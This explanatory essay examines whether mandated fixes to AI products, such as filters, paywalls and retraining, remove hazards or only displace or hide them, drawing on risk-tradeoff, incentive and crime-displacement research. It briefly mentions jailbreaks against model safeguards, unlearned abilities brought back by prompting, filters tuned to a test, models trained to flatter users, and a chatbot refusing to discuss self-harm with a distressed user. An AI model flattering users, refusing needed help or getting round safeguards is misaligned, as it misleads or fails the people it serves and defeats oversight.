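# When mandated fixes hide AI hazards instead of removing them

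## What it means to remove a hazard and what it means to hide it

A mandated fix is a safety change that a company makes because a law, order, recall or settlement requires it, or because an authority openly threatens one of these. Governments have long demanded such changes to wiring, cars and factory machines, and now also demand changes to artificial intelligence (AI) products that people already use. A fix can remove the danger, leave it in place but hidden, or shift it onto people nobody is watching, and complaints may stop in any of these cases.

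For example, a visitor to a rented home trips on an extension cord that runs across the living room to a lamp. The landlord tells the tenant to do something, so the tenant slides the cord under the rug, and nobody trips any more. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) advises against this because a carpet keeps the cord from releasing its heat, as it explains in *Limit Extension Cords to Reduce Risk of Fire*. In a later leaflet, *Household Extension Cords Can Cause Fires*, CPSC tells people to look for worn insulation and to treat a hot cord as a warning sign. The tenant has therefore replaced a tripping hazard with a fire hazard, and the rug makes its warning signs hard to notice.

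It is probably a bad swap. The University of Kentucky's *Extension Cord Safety* cites older CPSC estimates that extension cords cause about 4,000 injuries treated in emergency rooms each year, half of them from tripping, and about 3,300 home fires, which kill 50 people and injure about 270. These figures cover all extension cords, regardless of where they are placed. An electrician could have removed both hazards by installing a socket next to the lamp, so that no extension cord was needed.

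### Hazards, risks and where harm can go

A hazard is a thing or condition that can cause harm, such as a live wire or a model able to produce abusive images. Risk is how likely a hazard is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses almost the same definitions, taken from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines risk the same way.

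The difference matters whenever someone makes harm less likely without removing its source. Feakins and colleagues describe a nuclear plant that needs a harmful chemical and so gives protective equipment to the staff who handle it. Safety engineers call the risk that remains the residual risk, and someone has to decide to accept it.

Elimination means removing the hazard itself, as opposed to warning about it, fencing it off or limiting who can reach it. Whether a fix to an AI system counts as elimination depends largely on how the hazard is described. If an app has a button that undresses people in photographs, deleting the button eliminates the hazard only if the hazard is the button. If the hazard is a model able to make such pictures, it remains, and people can still reach it through another access point, meaning any app, website, social network or developer interface that leads to the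 same model. A regulator who describes the hazard narrowly may therefore get a fix that satisfies the description but leaves the model able to make the pictures. Feakins and colleagues find that research on advanced AI also describes hazards loosely. They ask whether a wrongly specified goal in a model becomes a hazardous event only once it could do billions of dollars of damage, and who is supposed to decide.

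When a fix doesn't eliminate a hazard, several things can happen to the harm. One is risk displacement, in which harm decreases where the fix applies but reappears in another place, product, group or form. Putting the cord under the rug changed the form of the harm. When an AI company closes one access point, its users may move the harm to another place.

Risk compensation occurs when people act less carefully because they feel safer, which offsets part of a safety measure's benefit. For example, a parent who hears that a chatbot now checks ages might stop asking what their child does with it.

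Harm is concealed when it continues where it was but nobody sees or counts it any longer. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as when a company redesigns its complaints page and receives half as many complaints as a result. An investigator can find displaced harm by counting in more places, but finding concealed harm requires a better count in the same place.

A fix can also reduce harm in places it did not cover, which is called diffusion of benefits. If a company retrains the model behind its own app, other firms' products that run on the same model may improve too, even though no order mentioned them.

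### The hierarchy of controls

*Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, sets out the standard ranking of workplace safety fixes. From most to least preferred, they are elimination of the hazard, substitution of something safer, engineering controls such as barriers, administrative controls such as instructions, and personal protective equipment. The first three work better because they control exposure without requiring much of people, whereas equipment such as a respirator works only if the worker wears it properly every day.

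ISO/IEC Guide 51 has a shorter version for products, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI. It puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for the user. The reasoning is much the same, in that safety built into the product is likely to last, whereas guards can fail and users can ignore instructions.

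The common AI fixes fit on the five levels roughly as follows. These placements are judgements, and some are arguable.

| Level | Workplace example | Nearest AI fix | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminate | Stop using a toxic chemical | Withdraw a feature; keep dangerous material out of the training data | The model's ability, if only the feature goes |
| Substitute | Plant-based ink for solvent-based ink | Retrain or replace the model | Suppressed abilities; new faults |
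| Engineer | Barriers, ventilation | Filters on requests and outputs | The same model behind the filter |
| Instruct | Training, limited access to machinery | Paywalls, age checks, warnings | The whole hazard, for anyone who gets through |
| Protect | Respirators, hard hats | Parental controls that a family must switch on | The whole hazard, for anyone without them |

Withdrawing a feature eliminates a hazard only when the model loses the underlying ability too. Otherwise, users may still be able to reach that ability in other ways. Filtering the training data comes closer to elimination, because a model that never learned something has nothing to suppress. But Ziosi and colleagues describe such filtering as deceptively difficult, because it is costly, filters make mistakes, and what counts as harmful depends on context. The evidence they review suggests that developers may be able to robustly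 prevent a model from learning complex scientific and engineering material, but not simpler tendencies such as toxicity.

Retraining looks like substitution, one model for another, so NIOSH's advice to compare a substitute's risks with the old ones before switching also applies here. Training a model on human approval, for instance, has produced models that flatter their users at the expense of the truth. Retraining may also leave some of the original hazard in place. Methods of "unlearning", which aim to delete a harmful ability from a finished model, suppress it in most situations, but determined users can bring it back with clever prompting or further training. Ziosi and colleagues warn that such fragile fixes create unjustified confidence, leading a company to release a model based on a reduction that doesn't last.

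A filter is an engineering control, but an imperfect one by NIOSH's criteria. The best engineering controls need little action from users and prevent users from interfering with them. A filter needs little action from users, but it often doesn't stop them from interfering with it. Models' built-in safeguards have the same weakness. One public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on seven companies' models, all in use at the time.

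Paywalls and age checks belong lower in the hierarchy of controls, since NIOSH counts limits on access to dangerous machinery as administrative controls. A paywall changes who can use the model but not what it does for them. It may still deter casual abusers, who would have to use a payment card that could be linked to what they do. An age check can protect children who would otherwise use the tool, but it does little for a child whose photograph an adult uploads.

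That last case shows where the workplace ranking fits AI badly. In a factory, the person who reads the warning is usually the one in danger, but an abusive image tool shows its warning to the user who may do the harm, and the person in the picture never sees it.

NIOSH says the lower levels can still be effective, and recommends them while an employer is putting something better in place. It also says that elimination and substitution are easiest at the design stage and hardest to bring into an existing process. A fix to a deployed AI product comes after the design stage, so companies under pressure are likely to try filters, paywalls and warnings first, even when they act in good faith.

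The EU has written a version of the hierarchy into law for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, a provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control the risks it can't eliminate, and then inform and, where appropriate, train the organisations that use the system. Because the first step is to eliminate "or reduce" risks, a provider can complete it with the hazard still there. Legislators have pushed the deadlines for these duties back to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a client alert from the law firm Paul, Weiss.

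Kaminski argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that risk regulation tends to focus on repairing a technology so that people can go on using it, and seldom on whether they should use it at all. Kaminski also argues that it works best on harms that are easy to count. If that's right, regulators will often accept a fix from the middle of the hierarchy and judge it by numbers that leave out part of the harm.

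### How a fix to an AI system comes to be required

The simplest route is a statutory duty, which binds every company in its scope without anyone having to open a case. The newest example is the EU ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban eliminates apps that have no other purpose, but it requires less of general image tools. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) notes that it binds a provider only where such output is the system's purpose or a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" outcome. According to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, a provider can also stay on the market with adequate technical safeguards, such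 as abuse detection, which means that a model able to make the images can remain on sale if its filter is good enough.

A regulator's order applies to a particular product. *Article 79* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a national authority to evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. If the system breaks the rules, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company does too little, the authority can restrict or ban the system on its national market. The company must correct all the affected systems it has supplied in the EU, but not those it has supplied elsewhere. Under *Article 82*, an authority can also act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

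"Recall" has a narrower meaning in the AI Act than in ordinary speech. It means getting a system back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service, or disabling it. "Withdrawal" means stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Elsewhere, a recall may leave the product in use and change its software, as Tesla's 2023 recall of its driver-assistance system did.

In a court settlement, the company agrees to change its product and the other side drops or narrows its claims. The terms cover only the points the other side thought to raise, and they do not bind competitors whose products have the same hazard.

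Finally, a company may change its product during an investigation, before any authority has ruled, as xAI did in early 2026 when it restricted the image tools of its chatbot Grok. Such a change is "mandated" only in a loose sense, because the threat is real but nobody has ordered this particular measure. The company chooses it, and has an incentive to pick the change that outsiders will notice soonest. There may be no legal text to check the change against, and the company may be free to undo it when attention moves on. It may also have acted for other reasons, such as bad publicity or nervous advertisers, which makes it hard to attribute the results to the regulator.

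### Counting the real fall in harm

Whatever the route, the same sum applies afterwards:

Real fall in harm = true fall where the fix applies − harm from less careful behaviour − harm that moved elsewhere + benefits that spread

The figure that a company or regulator announces is usually a different one:

Reported fall = true fall where the fix applies + harm that merely stopped being recorded

Suppose an image app logs 100 cases of abusive images a month. A regulator orders a filter, and the number of logged cases drops to 20 a month.

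| What happens (all numbers invented) | Cases | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases drop from 100 to 20 | 80 | 80, the reported fall |
| Cases that still happen in the app, unrecorded | −15 | 65, the true local fall |
| New cases because people are less careful | −5 | 60 |
| Cases that moved to other tools | −25 | 35 |
| Cases prevented elsewhere | +10 | 45, the real fall |

The 15 might be images that users now make in private chats, which the log doesn't cover. The 5 might come from people who trust the filter and post photographs they once kept private, which strangers then misuse with another program. Another 25 cases come from former users who switched to a different app. The 10 count in the fix's favor because a partner company copied the filter and had that many fewer cases in its own product. The fix did reduce harm, by a little over half as much as the log suggests. But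 if 60 cases had moved to other apps and the partner company had seen no benefit, the real fall would have been zero, and the reported fall would still have been 80.

Harm from carelessness should have its own row only if it isn't already among the 20 recorded or 15 unrecorded cases. Otherwise it is counted twice. The 100 should be the number of cases that would have occurred without the fix, and last month's log may be a poor guide to that if the app was growing quickly. Counting cases also treats them as equally bad, though a fire is worse than a stumble over a cord. If the 25 users who left went to a tool that makes more realistic images, 25 understates the harm that moved to that tool.

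The number of unrecorded cases is the hardest to get. Outside the EU, companies report AI incidents largely by choice, and Ziosi and colleagues find that the public databases lean towards high-profile misuse, under-represent failures on the developers' side, and are poor at capturing harm that builds up over time. They cite a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, after months of separate chats with ChatGPT that contained harmful advice and 1,275 mentions of suicide. A log of single harmful answers can miss harm of that kind both before and after a fix, which would make the 100 as unreliable as the 20.

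## The case that ordered fixes move the danger

The claim that safety orders move danger is much older than AI. Thomas Edison made it in 1889 against burying high-voltage wires, and the economist Sam Peltzman made a version of it in 1975 about safer cars. Whipple's *Redistributing Risk* (1985) made the general argument that a safety rule can either reduce a risk or pass it to another technology or to other people. One of its examples was the pesticide EDB. The leading alternatives might have been no safer, and researchers had studied them less, so a ban could replace a known danger with an undetected one.

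In *Risk vs. Risk*, Graham and Wiener (1995) gave the claim its standard form, with case studies from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. A rule aims to reduce what they call a "target risk", but it may create or increase other risks, which they call "countervailing risks". They argue that regulators focus on target risks and often neglect countervailing ones.

People who make this case don't conclude that governments should regulate less. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* ("iatrogenic" describes harm caused by medical care), Wiener (1998) argues that regulators should look for the side effects of their rules as doctors look for the side effects of drugs. Wiener thinks three decades of risk regulation almost certainly did more good than harm, but that regulators could have done much better.

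### Four ways to move a risk

Graham and Wiener classify countervailing risks by whether the new harm is the same type as the old one and whether it falls on the same people.

| Outcome | Type of harm | People harmed | Example | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same | The US banned cyclamate sweeteners over cancer fears, and consumers turned to saccharin, which then came under the same suspicion | Users who lose access to one image app make the same pictures of the same victims in another |
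| Risk substitution | Different | Same | The flame retardant Tris protected children in pyjamas from fire but raised their risk of some cancers | A chatbot that refuses to discuss self-harm leaves a distressed user with no help |
| Risk transfer | Same | Different | Airbags saved adults in crashes but killed some children | A filter protects celebrities, so abusers make pictures of classmates |
| Risk transformation | Different | Different | Cleaning up a toxic waste site protects residents from chemicals but exposes workers to accidents | An age check protects children, but a leak of its identity documents exposes adults to fraud |

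The sweetener and pyjama examples come from *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, a critique of the method by Rascoff and Revesz. The airbag and waste-site examples come from Wiener. The AI examples are invented, and some of the real ones could arguably go in another row.

One rule can have several of these effects at once. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's review of the book, summarises Graham's chapter on US fuel-economy standards. Cars that use less fuel are cheaper to run, so people drive more. The standards also make new cars more expensive, so people keep their older, less efficient cars for longer. Most seriously, manufacturers responded by making cars smaller, which put occupants at greater risk of injury and death in a crash. A regulator who measured only the fuel economy of new cars would have missed these effects.

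Weighing both risks can also show that a suspect measure is justified. Another chapter considers the advice to eat more fish, which exposes people to toxic chemicals that can cause cancer. In most circumstances, that risk is tiny compared with the reduction in heart disease.

Graham and Wiener think society can sometimes reduce competing risks together instead of choosing which to bear. Weaker airbags would have killed fewer children but saved fewer adults. Putting children in the back seat, and fitting airbags that adjust to the person in front of them, reduces both risks. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, calls such a change a "risk-superior move". An AI company might make one by retraining a model so that it no longer makes abusive images through any access point, instead of filtering one app.

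The four outcomes all describe harm that moves or changes, but none covers concealment. The economics of incentives best explains why a company under pressure might hide harm instead of removing it.

### Why pressure favours what can be seen

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study what happens when someone pays a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. Their main example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that this fear is consistent with ordinary economic reasoning, because a reward for one task makes people work harder but also draws their attention away from the others.

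Suppose an AI company has ten engineer-weeks a month to spend on reducing abusive images. It can spend them on public posts, where a regulator counts the images, or on private chats, where nobody does. In either place, each of the first five weeks of work prevents 8 cases and each later week prevents 2. (These numbers are invented.)

| Weeks on public posts | Weeks on private chats | Recorded cases prevented | All cases prevented |
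|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 40 | 80 |
| 8 | 2 | 46 | 62 |
| 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

If the regulator threatens a fine that depends on the recorded cases, the company does best by spending all ten weeks on public posts. Recorded cases then fall by 10, but actual cases rise by 30, even though nobody has lied and the engineers have worked as hard as before.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out how strongly to reward the measured task. If the measurement is exact, their answer simplifies to:

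Best reward = B₁ − k × B₂

Here B₁ is the value of one more hour on the measured task, B₂ is the value of one more hour on the unmeasured task, and k is the number of unmeasured hours lost for each extra measured hour. If both tasks are worth 10 an hour and each extra hour on the measured task takes half an hour from the unmeasured one, the best reward is 5. If the unmeasured task is instead worth 30 an hour, the best reward is −5, so the employer should discourage the measured work. The full formula divides the result by a number greater than 1, which grows with the noise in the measurement and the worker's dislike of risk.

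When work on one task makes the other easier, k is negative and the best reward goes up. Retraining a model could have this effect if it cleans up private chats as well as public posts. A regulator could then push hard for a lower public count without losing anything. The danger is greatest with fixes such as a filter on public posts, which take up engineers' time and do nothing for the private chats.

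The same analysis suggests some remedies. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that contracts to remodel a home seldom pay a bonus for finishing on time, though delays are common and disruptive. They suggest this is because a builder in a hurry would skimp on care and attention to detail, which homeowners can't easily measure. Commercial building contracts do often reward punctuality, because the work is more standardised and buyers can check its quality. They also recommend dividing jobs so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and someone else does the rest. An AI company could likewise give private chats to a separate team, whose staff would have no reason to neglect them for the work the regulator counts.

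This argument depends on workers doing some of the unmeasured task without extra pay. Most teachers probably want to teach more than the test, but it is much less certain that a company would spend five weeks on private chats if the regulator went away. If the company would have spent no time on them, pressure on public posts has displaced no work, and any harm the order prevents is a gain.

The 1991 paper is theoretical, and the evidence it cites comes from other people's research on pay and employment. For instance, electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, instead of using outside agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), adds the case of Wells Fargo, a US bank where strong bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. These examples show that people respond to what is measured, but they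 concern employees and contractors, so applying the model to a regulator and a company is an analogy, though a fairly close one.

Regulators are under pressure too. Esty reports Graham and Wiener's explanation that policy often follows recent, big, visible problems. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill caused far more outrage than burning coal, despite coal's well-documented damage to the air. Regulators can also easily disregard harm that is spread thinly over many people or falls outside their legal remit. A regulator facing a scandal about one app therefore has good reason to want a fix to that app that it can announce. If the harm moves to a small foreign app, it may be another agency's responsibility or no agency's. The same visible fix can satisfy both the company and the regulator without either intending to deceive anyone.

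The inspections that ought to catch this can have the same weakness. Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, made the best-known argument for this in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Auditing had spread from company accounts to much of British public life, including hospitals and universities. Auditors often couldn't judge the work itself, so they checked the organisation's own systems for controlling it. Organisations learned to produce the records that auditors wanted. Some kept this paperwork separate from the real work and others let it change the work, but the audit reassured the public either way.

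An AI company could pass such an audit with a written procedure for reviewing abusive images, a manager in charge of it and minutes of every meeting, even if nobody counted the images. But Power's book is an interpretation of how institutions changed, and it gives no estimate of how much harm audits miss. The criticism applies much less to the audits that do test the work directly.

### The same argument about AI

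*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, a white paper from December 2025 (Paz, 2025), makes the most sweeping version of this case for AI. Paz objects to laws such as the EU AI Act, which sort AI systems into risk categories and put heavier duties on the riskier ones, because they treat risk as a fixed property of a system. Paz thinks risk depends on how companies, users and regulators react to one another. A company facing heavy duties may split a product into parts that each fall below the threshold, move a function to another country, or leave its customers to deal with the risk. Harm then moves from regulated to unregulated domains, from visible to opaque actors, and from centralised to decentralised infrastructure.

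These reactions are plausible, and the incentive model above gives a reason to expect some of them. But Paz infers them from the general behaviour of complex systems and does not measure a case in which an AI rule had this effect. The claim is also hard to test, because if recorded harm falls after a rule, a believer can always say that the rest has moved somewhere less visible. Testing it would require predicting where the harm will move and measuring it there too. Paz proposes simulating rules before adopting them and monitoring their effects afterwards, which might supply such predictions.

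Kaminski argues that regulators prefer to repair a technology, a habit Kaminski calls "techno-correctionist", borrowing the term from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin. Suppose a hiring tool discriminates against some applicants. A techno-correctionist regulator asks the company to test the tool and reduce its bias, and may never ask whether employers should use such a tool at all. Someone also has to decide how much bias is acceptable, a political choice that can look technical once an engineer has turned it into a number.

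Kaminski adds that risk regulation usually doesn't compensate people when prevention fails. Replacing lawsuits with risk assessments would also remove a way to discover hidden harm, because a lawsuit can reveal an injury that the company's own assessment left out. Kaminski also cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who argues that companies have responded to privacy law with "symbols of compliance" instead of real protection, much as Power would expect.

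The evidence is a close reading of laws and proposals, together with the record of risk regulation in other fields. It shows what such laws leave out but doesn't measure the resulting effects on people. Kaminski was writing in 2023, before the EU finished its AI Act. The EU's later ban on nudification apps shows that legislators will sometimes decide a product shouldn't exist.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Yew and Judge argue that companies use safety and privacy techniques to avoid or steer regulation. They borrow the idea from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described how the makers of file-sharing networks designed their software to get around copyright law.

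Yew and Judge's clearest example of avoidance is end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company that carries a message from reading it. Meta presented encryption in Messenger as a privacy and safety measure. Yew and Judge point out that it can also spare a company the cost of moderating messages and answering official requests for them. They don't claim that encryption fails to protect privacy. But a company that can't read messages can't count the abuse in them either, so encryption could hide harm from a regulator even while it protects users from snooping.

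Companies steer lawmakers through argument. In 2024 Anthropic said in response to a proposed California law, SB 1047, that the young science of AI evaluation was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge think that statements like this direct lawmakers towards voluntary standards, on which the companies are the leading experts. They may be right, but the science really was young, and a company can make a sound argument that also suits it. Yew and Judge document what companies said and what they stood to gain, but they don't show that any particular rule became weaker as a result, or that more people came to harm.

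### How often does the danger really move?

The airbag figures are the best numbers in any of these works. According to Wiener's account of US government data, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 people and killed 19 drivers by 1997, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children. A regulator looking only at the total would have missed how badly the added risk fell on children. But even passenger-side airbags prevented much more harm than they moved, saving about five people for every child they killed.

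Other examples are weaker than they look. Wiener warns that the danger to workers at a waste site counts only to the extent that it exceeds the danger of the jobs they would otherwise have had. The case against saccharin rested largely on tumours in rats, and the US National Toxicology Program removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens in 2000. Rascoff and Revesz describe a dispute in which opponents of a stricter limit on ground-level ozone argued that the limit would let through more ultraviolet light and so cause skin cancer and cataracts. In 1999 a court told the US Environmental Protection Agency to consider this. In 2001 the agency judged the extra harm negligible compared with the benefits, though critics said it had given the evidence too little weight.

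A list of examples can't show how common the problem is, because people add cases only when danger seems to have moved. Whipple admitted that nobody knew how common such cases were, and thought that many if not most safety measures worked without conspicuous shifts in risk. In medicine, the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which Wiener cites, sampled more than 30,000 hospital records in New York and found that care had injured patients in 3.7% of hospital stays. Nobody in this debate offers a comparable sample of safety orders, let alone of orders about AI.

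Rascoff and Revesz think the method biases the result, because people who search only for harmful side effects will find only those. Tighter US limits on carbon monoxide from cars, for example, had the added benefit of reducing deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Graham and Wiener had said that a full analysis should include such benefits, but Rascoff and Revesz argue that courts and White House reviewers gave more attention to the harms, which helped opponents of regulation. The economist Albert Hirschman had already noted that opponents of reform readily claim it will backfire.

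The most direct test is a literature review by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2008), *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*. They examined numerous supposed tradeoffs and concluded that only a small number were genuine. In some cases, the second risk didn't exist or never materialised. Graham and Wiener (2008) published a rejoinder, *Empirical evidence for risk-risk tradeoffs*, so the count is in dispute.

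It also depends on what counts as a tradeoff. Hansen and colleagues found that in many of the cases, a safer alternative was available when the regulator acted. Nobody had to accept one danger to escape another in those cases, but the second danger may still have been real. Similarly, a company that restricts one app may send the harm elsewhere, even if it had the safer option of retraining the model behind the app.

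## The case that ordered fixes work if the rule is well written

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), Albert Hirschman sorts two centuries of attacks on civil rights, universal suffrage and the welfare state into three kinds. The perversity argument is that a reform will worsen the problem it aims to solve. The futility argument is that it will make no difference, and the jeopardy argument is that it will endanger an earlier achievement. His definitions, quoted in the blog post *Reactionary rhetoric*, are sweeping. For example, the perversity argument holds that "any purposive action" to improve society makes things worse. According to The New York Review of Books, Hirschman shows that these objections are mechanical, exaggerated and often wrong.

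All three arguments appear in *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. It compares AI rules with nineteenth-century laws that required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of every motor car. The flag kept cars to walking pace, so people lost the main benefit of owning one. The post argues that it also gave bystanders a false sense of security, because they never learned to look out for faster traffic. AI rules may likewise miss the real risks (futility), give the public a false sense of security (perversity) and delay the technology's benefits (roughly jeopardy, though Hirschman meant the loss of gains that people already have). The post offers no accident figures from the red-flag years and no example of an AI rule that made anyone careless.

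The jeopardy argument also has official backing. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, describe how the Trump administration began dismantling the previous government's AI policies, which it regarded as barriers to innovation. They also found that AI committees in 18 US states stressed benefits more than risks in their reports, so even officials who are considering new rules are probably receptive to the argument.

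None of this makes the argument false. There is reason to distrust the confidence of people who keep predicting harm without measuring it, but the flame retardant Tris did expose children to a cancer risk. The false sense of security described in the AEI post is ordinary risk compensation, which researchers can measure.

But perversity and futility are much stronger claims than displacement. In the invented image app described earlier, a filter truly prevented 65 cases a month, while another 25 moved to other tools. Those 25 cases are real displacement. To show that the filter was futile, a critic would have to find 65 cases of new or displaced harm a month, after subtracting any benefits that spread. Showing that it was perverse would take more than 65. Passenger-side airbags killed children but still fell far short of either standard.

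Hirschman didn't think reformers should ignore warnings. He ends *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, as quoted in the book's entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, by advising readers to assess the risks of both action and inaction and guard against them as far as possible. He also warns about alarmists on both sides, since the worst does not always happen.

### How often crime moves when someone blocks it

Nobody has counted how often safety orders move danger elsewhere instead of removing it. Criminologists faced the same objection to crime prevention, that a burglar who finds one house locked will try the next, and they have counted how often crime moves.

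*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) is the best-known count. It reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means changing places, products or routines to make crime harder or less rewarding. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 had checked whether crime moved or benefits spread, often in several ways. Two reviewers independently judged whether each check was consistent with either effect, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*. The results below come from the same centre's *The Evidence on Displacement*, but the examples are invented.

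| What may shift | Example | Checks | Crime moved | Benefits spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Thieves try the next street | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | Car thieves turn to burglary | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | Thieves choose cars without alarms | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | Thieves steal keys instead of forcing locks | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | Thieves wait until the guard goes home | 31 | 36% | 16% |
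| All | | 572 | 26% | 27% |

These are percentages of checks, so they don't mean that 26% of the prevented crime moved. Only 13 of the studies allowed a comparison of how much crime moved with how much was prevented. In those, when crime did move to nearby areas, less moved on average than was prevented.

The totals are nearly equal in large part because of the checks on place, where benefits spread more often than crime moved. In the other four rows combined, crime moved in 28% of checks and benefits spread in 17%. Those rows may be the better guide to AI, because someone blocked by one app can easily switch tools, reword the request or choose another victim.

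Earlier reviews differed on how often displacement occurs, but most found it limited. John Eck reported in 1993 that 91% of 33 studies had found little or none. A year later, René Hesseling found that 40% of 55 studies reported none and the rest reported at least some. A later review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, also found displacement uncommon across 43 studies of measures in larger areas, where a criminal would have to travel further to escape them.

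All these counts may be too low. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that offenders may move to places that supply no data, or switch to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud. About half of the original evaluations didn't examine displacement, and they may differ from those that did.

Whether crime moves depends largely on how motivated offenders are, what skills they have, and whether other opportunities are nearby. A casual shoplifter probably won't cross town because the local supermarket has better security. When police and street closures broke up a street prostitution market in London, researchers found little evidence that the women had moved elsewhere, and many had left the trade. Career criminals and people paying for an addiction are more likely to find another way to offend.

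By the same reasoning, a filter on a popular image app should stop many casual users, especially those who only tried a button because it was in front of them. Determined users may easily find another app. The crime reviews are therefore a reason to reject the idea that all the harm moves elsewhere, but they don't show what percentage would move with AI.

The reviews are useful evidence about how users react, but they show very little about concealment by companies. A burglar doesn't design the lock or keep the crime figures, whereas a company under an order usually designs its own fix and often holds the only records of whether it worked.

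### What vehicle standards achieved

The US government ordered carmakers to meet safety standards and then spent decades estimating the result. The fullest estimate is in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015), which Charles Kahane wrote for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Kahane took the number of people who died in crashes and used the agency's estimates of how well each safety technology works to calculate how many more would have died without any of them. He estimated that the technologies saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012, including 27,621 in 2012. Seat belts accounted for more than half of the total.

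Regulators can't take credit for all of those lives, because the total includes lives saved by equipment that manufacturers fitted before a standard required it, and by some improvements that no standard ever required. Seat belts also needed a second kind of law. Federal standards put them in new cars from 1968, but most Americans didn't wear them until after states began to require it in the 1980s.

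Kahane's method also misses any crashes that the equipment causes, because it measures only how much the equipment protects people in the crashes that happen. If belts made drivers careless, the extra crashes would add to the deaths that Kahane started with, but the calculation would still count every survivor as a life saved by belts. However, careless driving would have had to kill more than 600,000 additional people to cancel the benefit.

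### Three kinds of rule and how companies can satisfy them emptily

Whether an ordered fix saves many lives or achieves little may depend on how the rule is written. People who take this view accept many of the sceptics' examples, but argue that harm tends to move or disappear from view when a rule rewards the wrong thing, and that regulators can often choose a better rule.

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer explain that a regulator can intervene when a company plans its work, when it carries the work out, or when the results appear. A management rule applies to the planning and requires the company to assess, document and manage its own risks. A design rule applies to the work itself and requires the company to install a particular measure. A performance rule requires a result and lets the company choose how to achieve it.

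| Kind of rule | Possible order to an image app | How the company could satisfy it emptily |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Install a filter on every request | Install one that catches very little |
| Performance | Let through no more than 1 in 1,000 abusive requests in a test | Tune the filter to the test's wording |
| Management | Assess the risk of abusive images and keep a plan to reduce it | Write a good plan that changes nothing |

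Compliance with a design rule is easy to check, because the required measure is either there or it isn't. But the regulator has to know in advance what will work, and a company has no reason to do better once it has installed the measure. A rule that names one kind of filter could also become useless when users find a way around that filter.

Performance rules avoid that problem and give companies a reason to look for cheaper or better methods. Meta's 2022 settlement over housing advertisements used one, with numerical targets and an outside reviewer. But someone has to choose the measurement, and companies can exploit it, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that met emissions limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road.

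A bad measurement can mislead people even when nobody cheats. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) discusses a US healthcare model that used past spending to estimate how ill patients were. Less was spent on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers were worried about bias but didn't notice that their measure hid it. The model would have met a rule that required accurate predictions of spending.

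Coglianese and Lazer recommend design rules where companies are similar enough for one measure to suit them all, and performance rules where the regulator can measure results cheaply. When companies differ and results are hard to measure, it may be better to use management rules, which make each company study its own risks, since it knows its own business best. In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash describe the government's role as directing organisations to regulate themselves while keeping the power to check how well they do it.

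AI seems to fit that description, which helps explain why legislators like management rules for it. But the difficulty of measuring results, which makes these rules attractive, also makes it hard to tell a good plan from an empty one. Kroll and colleagues warn of companies that treat risk management as an end in itself. They also describe how Boeing, under business pressure, cut back safety work on a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military aircraft was enough evidence. The subsystem worked differently in the new aircraft, the pilots weren't told how, and a series of fatal crashes followed.

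The environmental record is moderately encouraging. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash conclude that these strategies can yield positive results, but are unlikely to yield results large or reliable enough for society to depend mainly on them. That suggests using management rules alongside rules that require a result, at least where someone can measure it.

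### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

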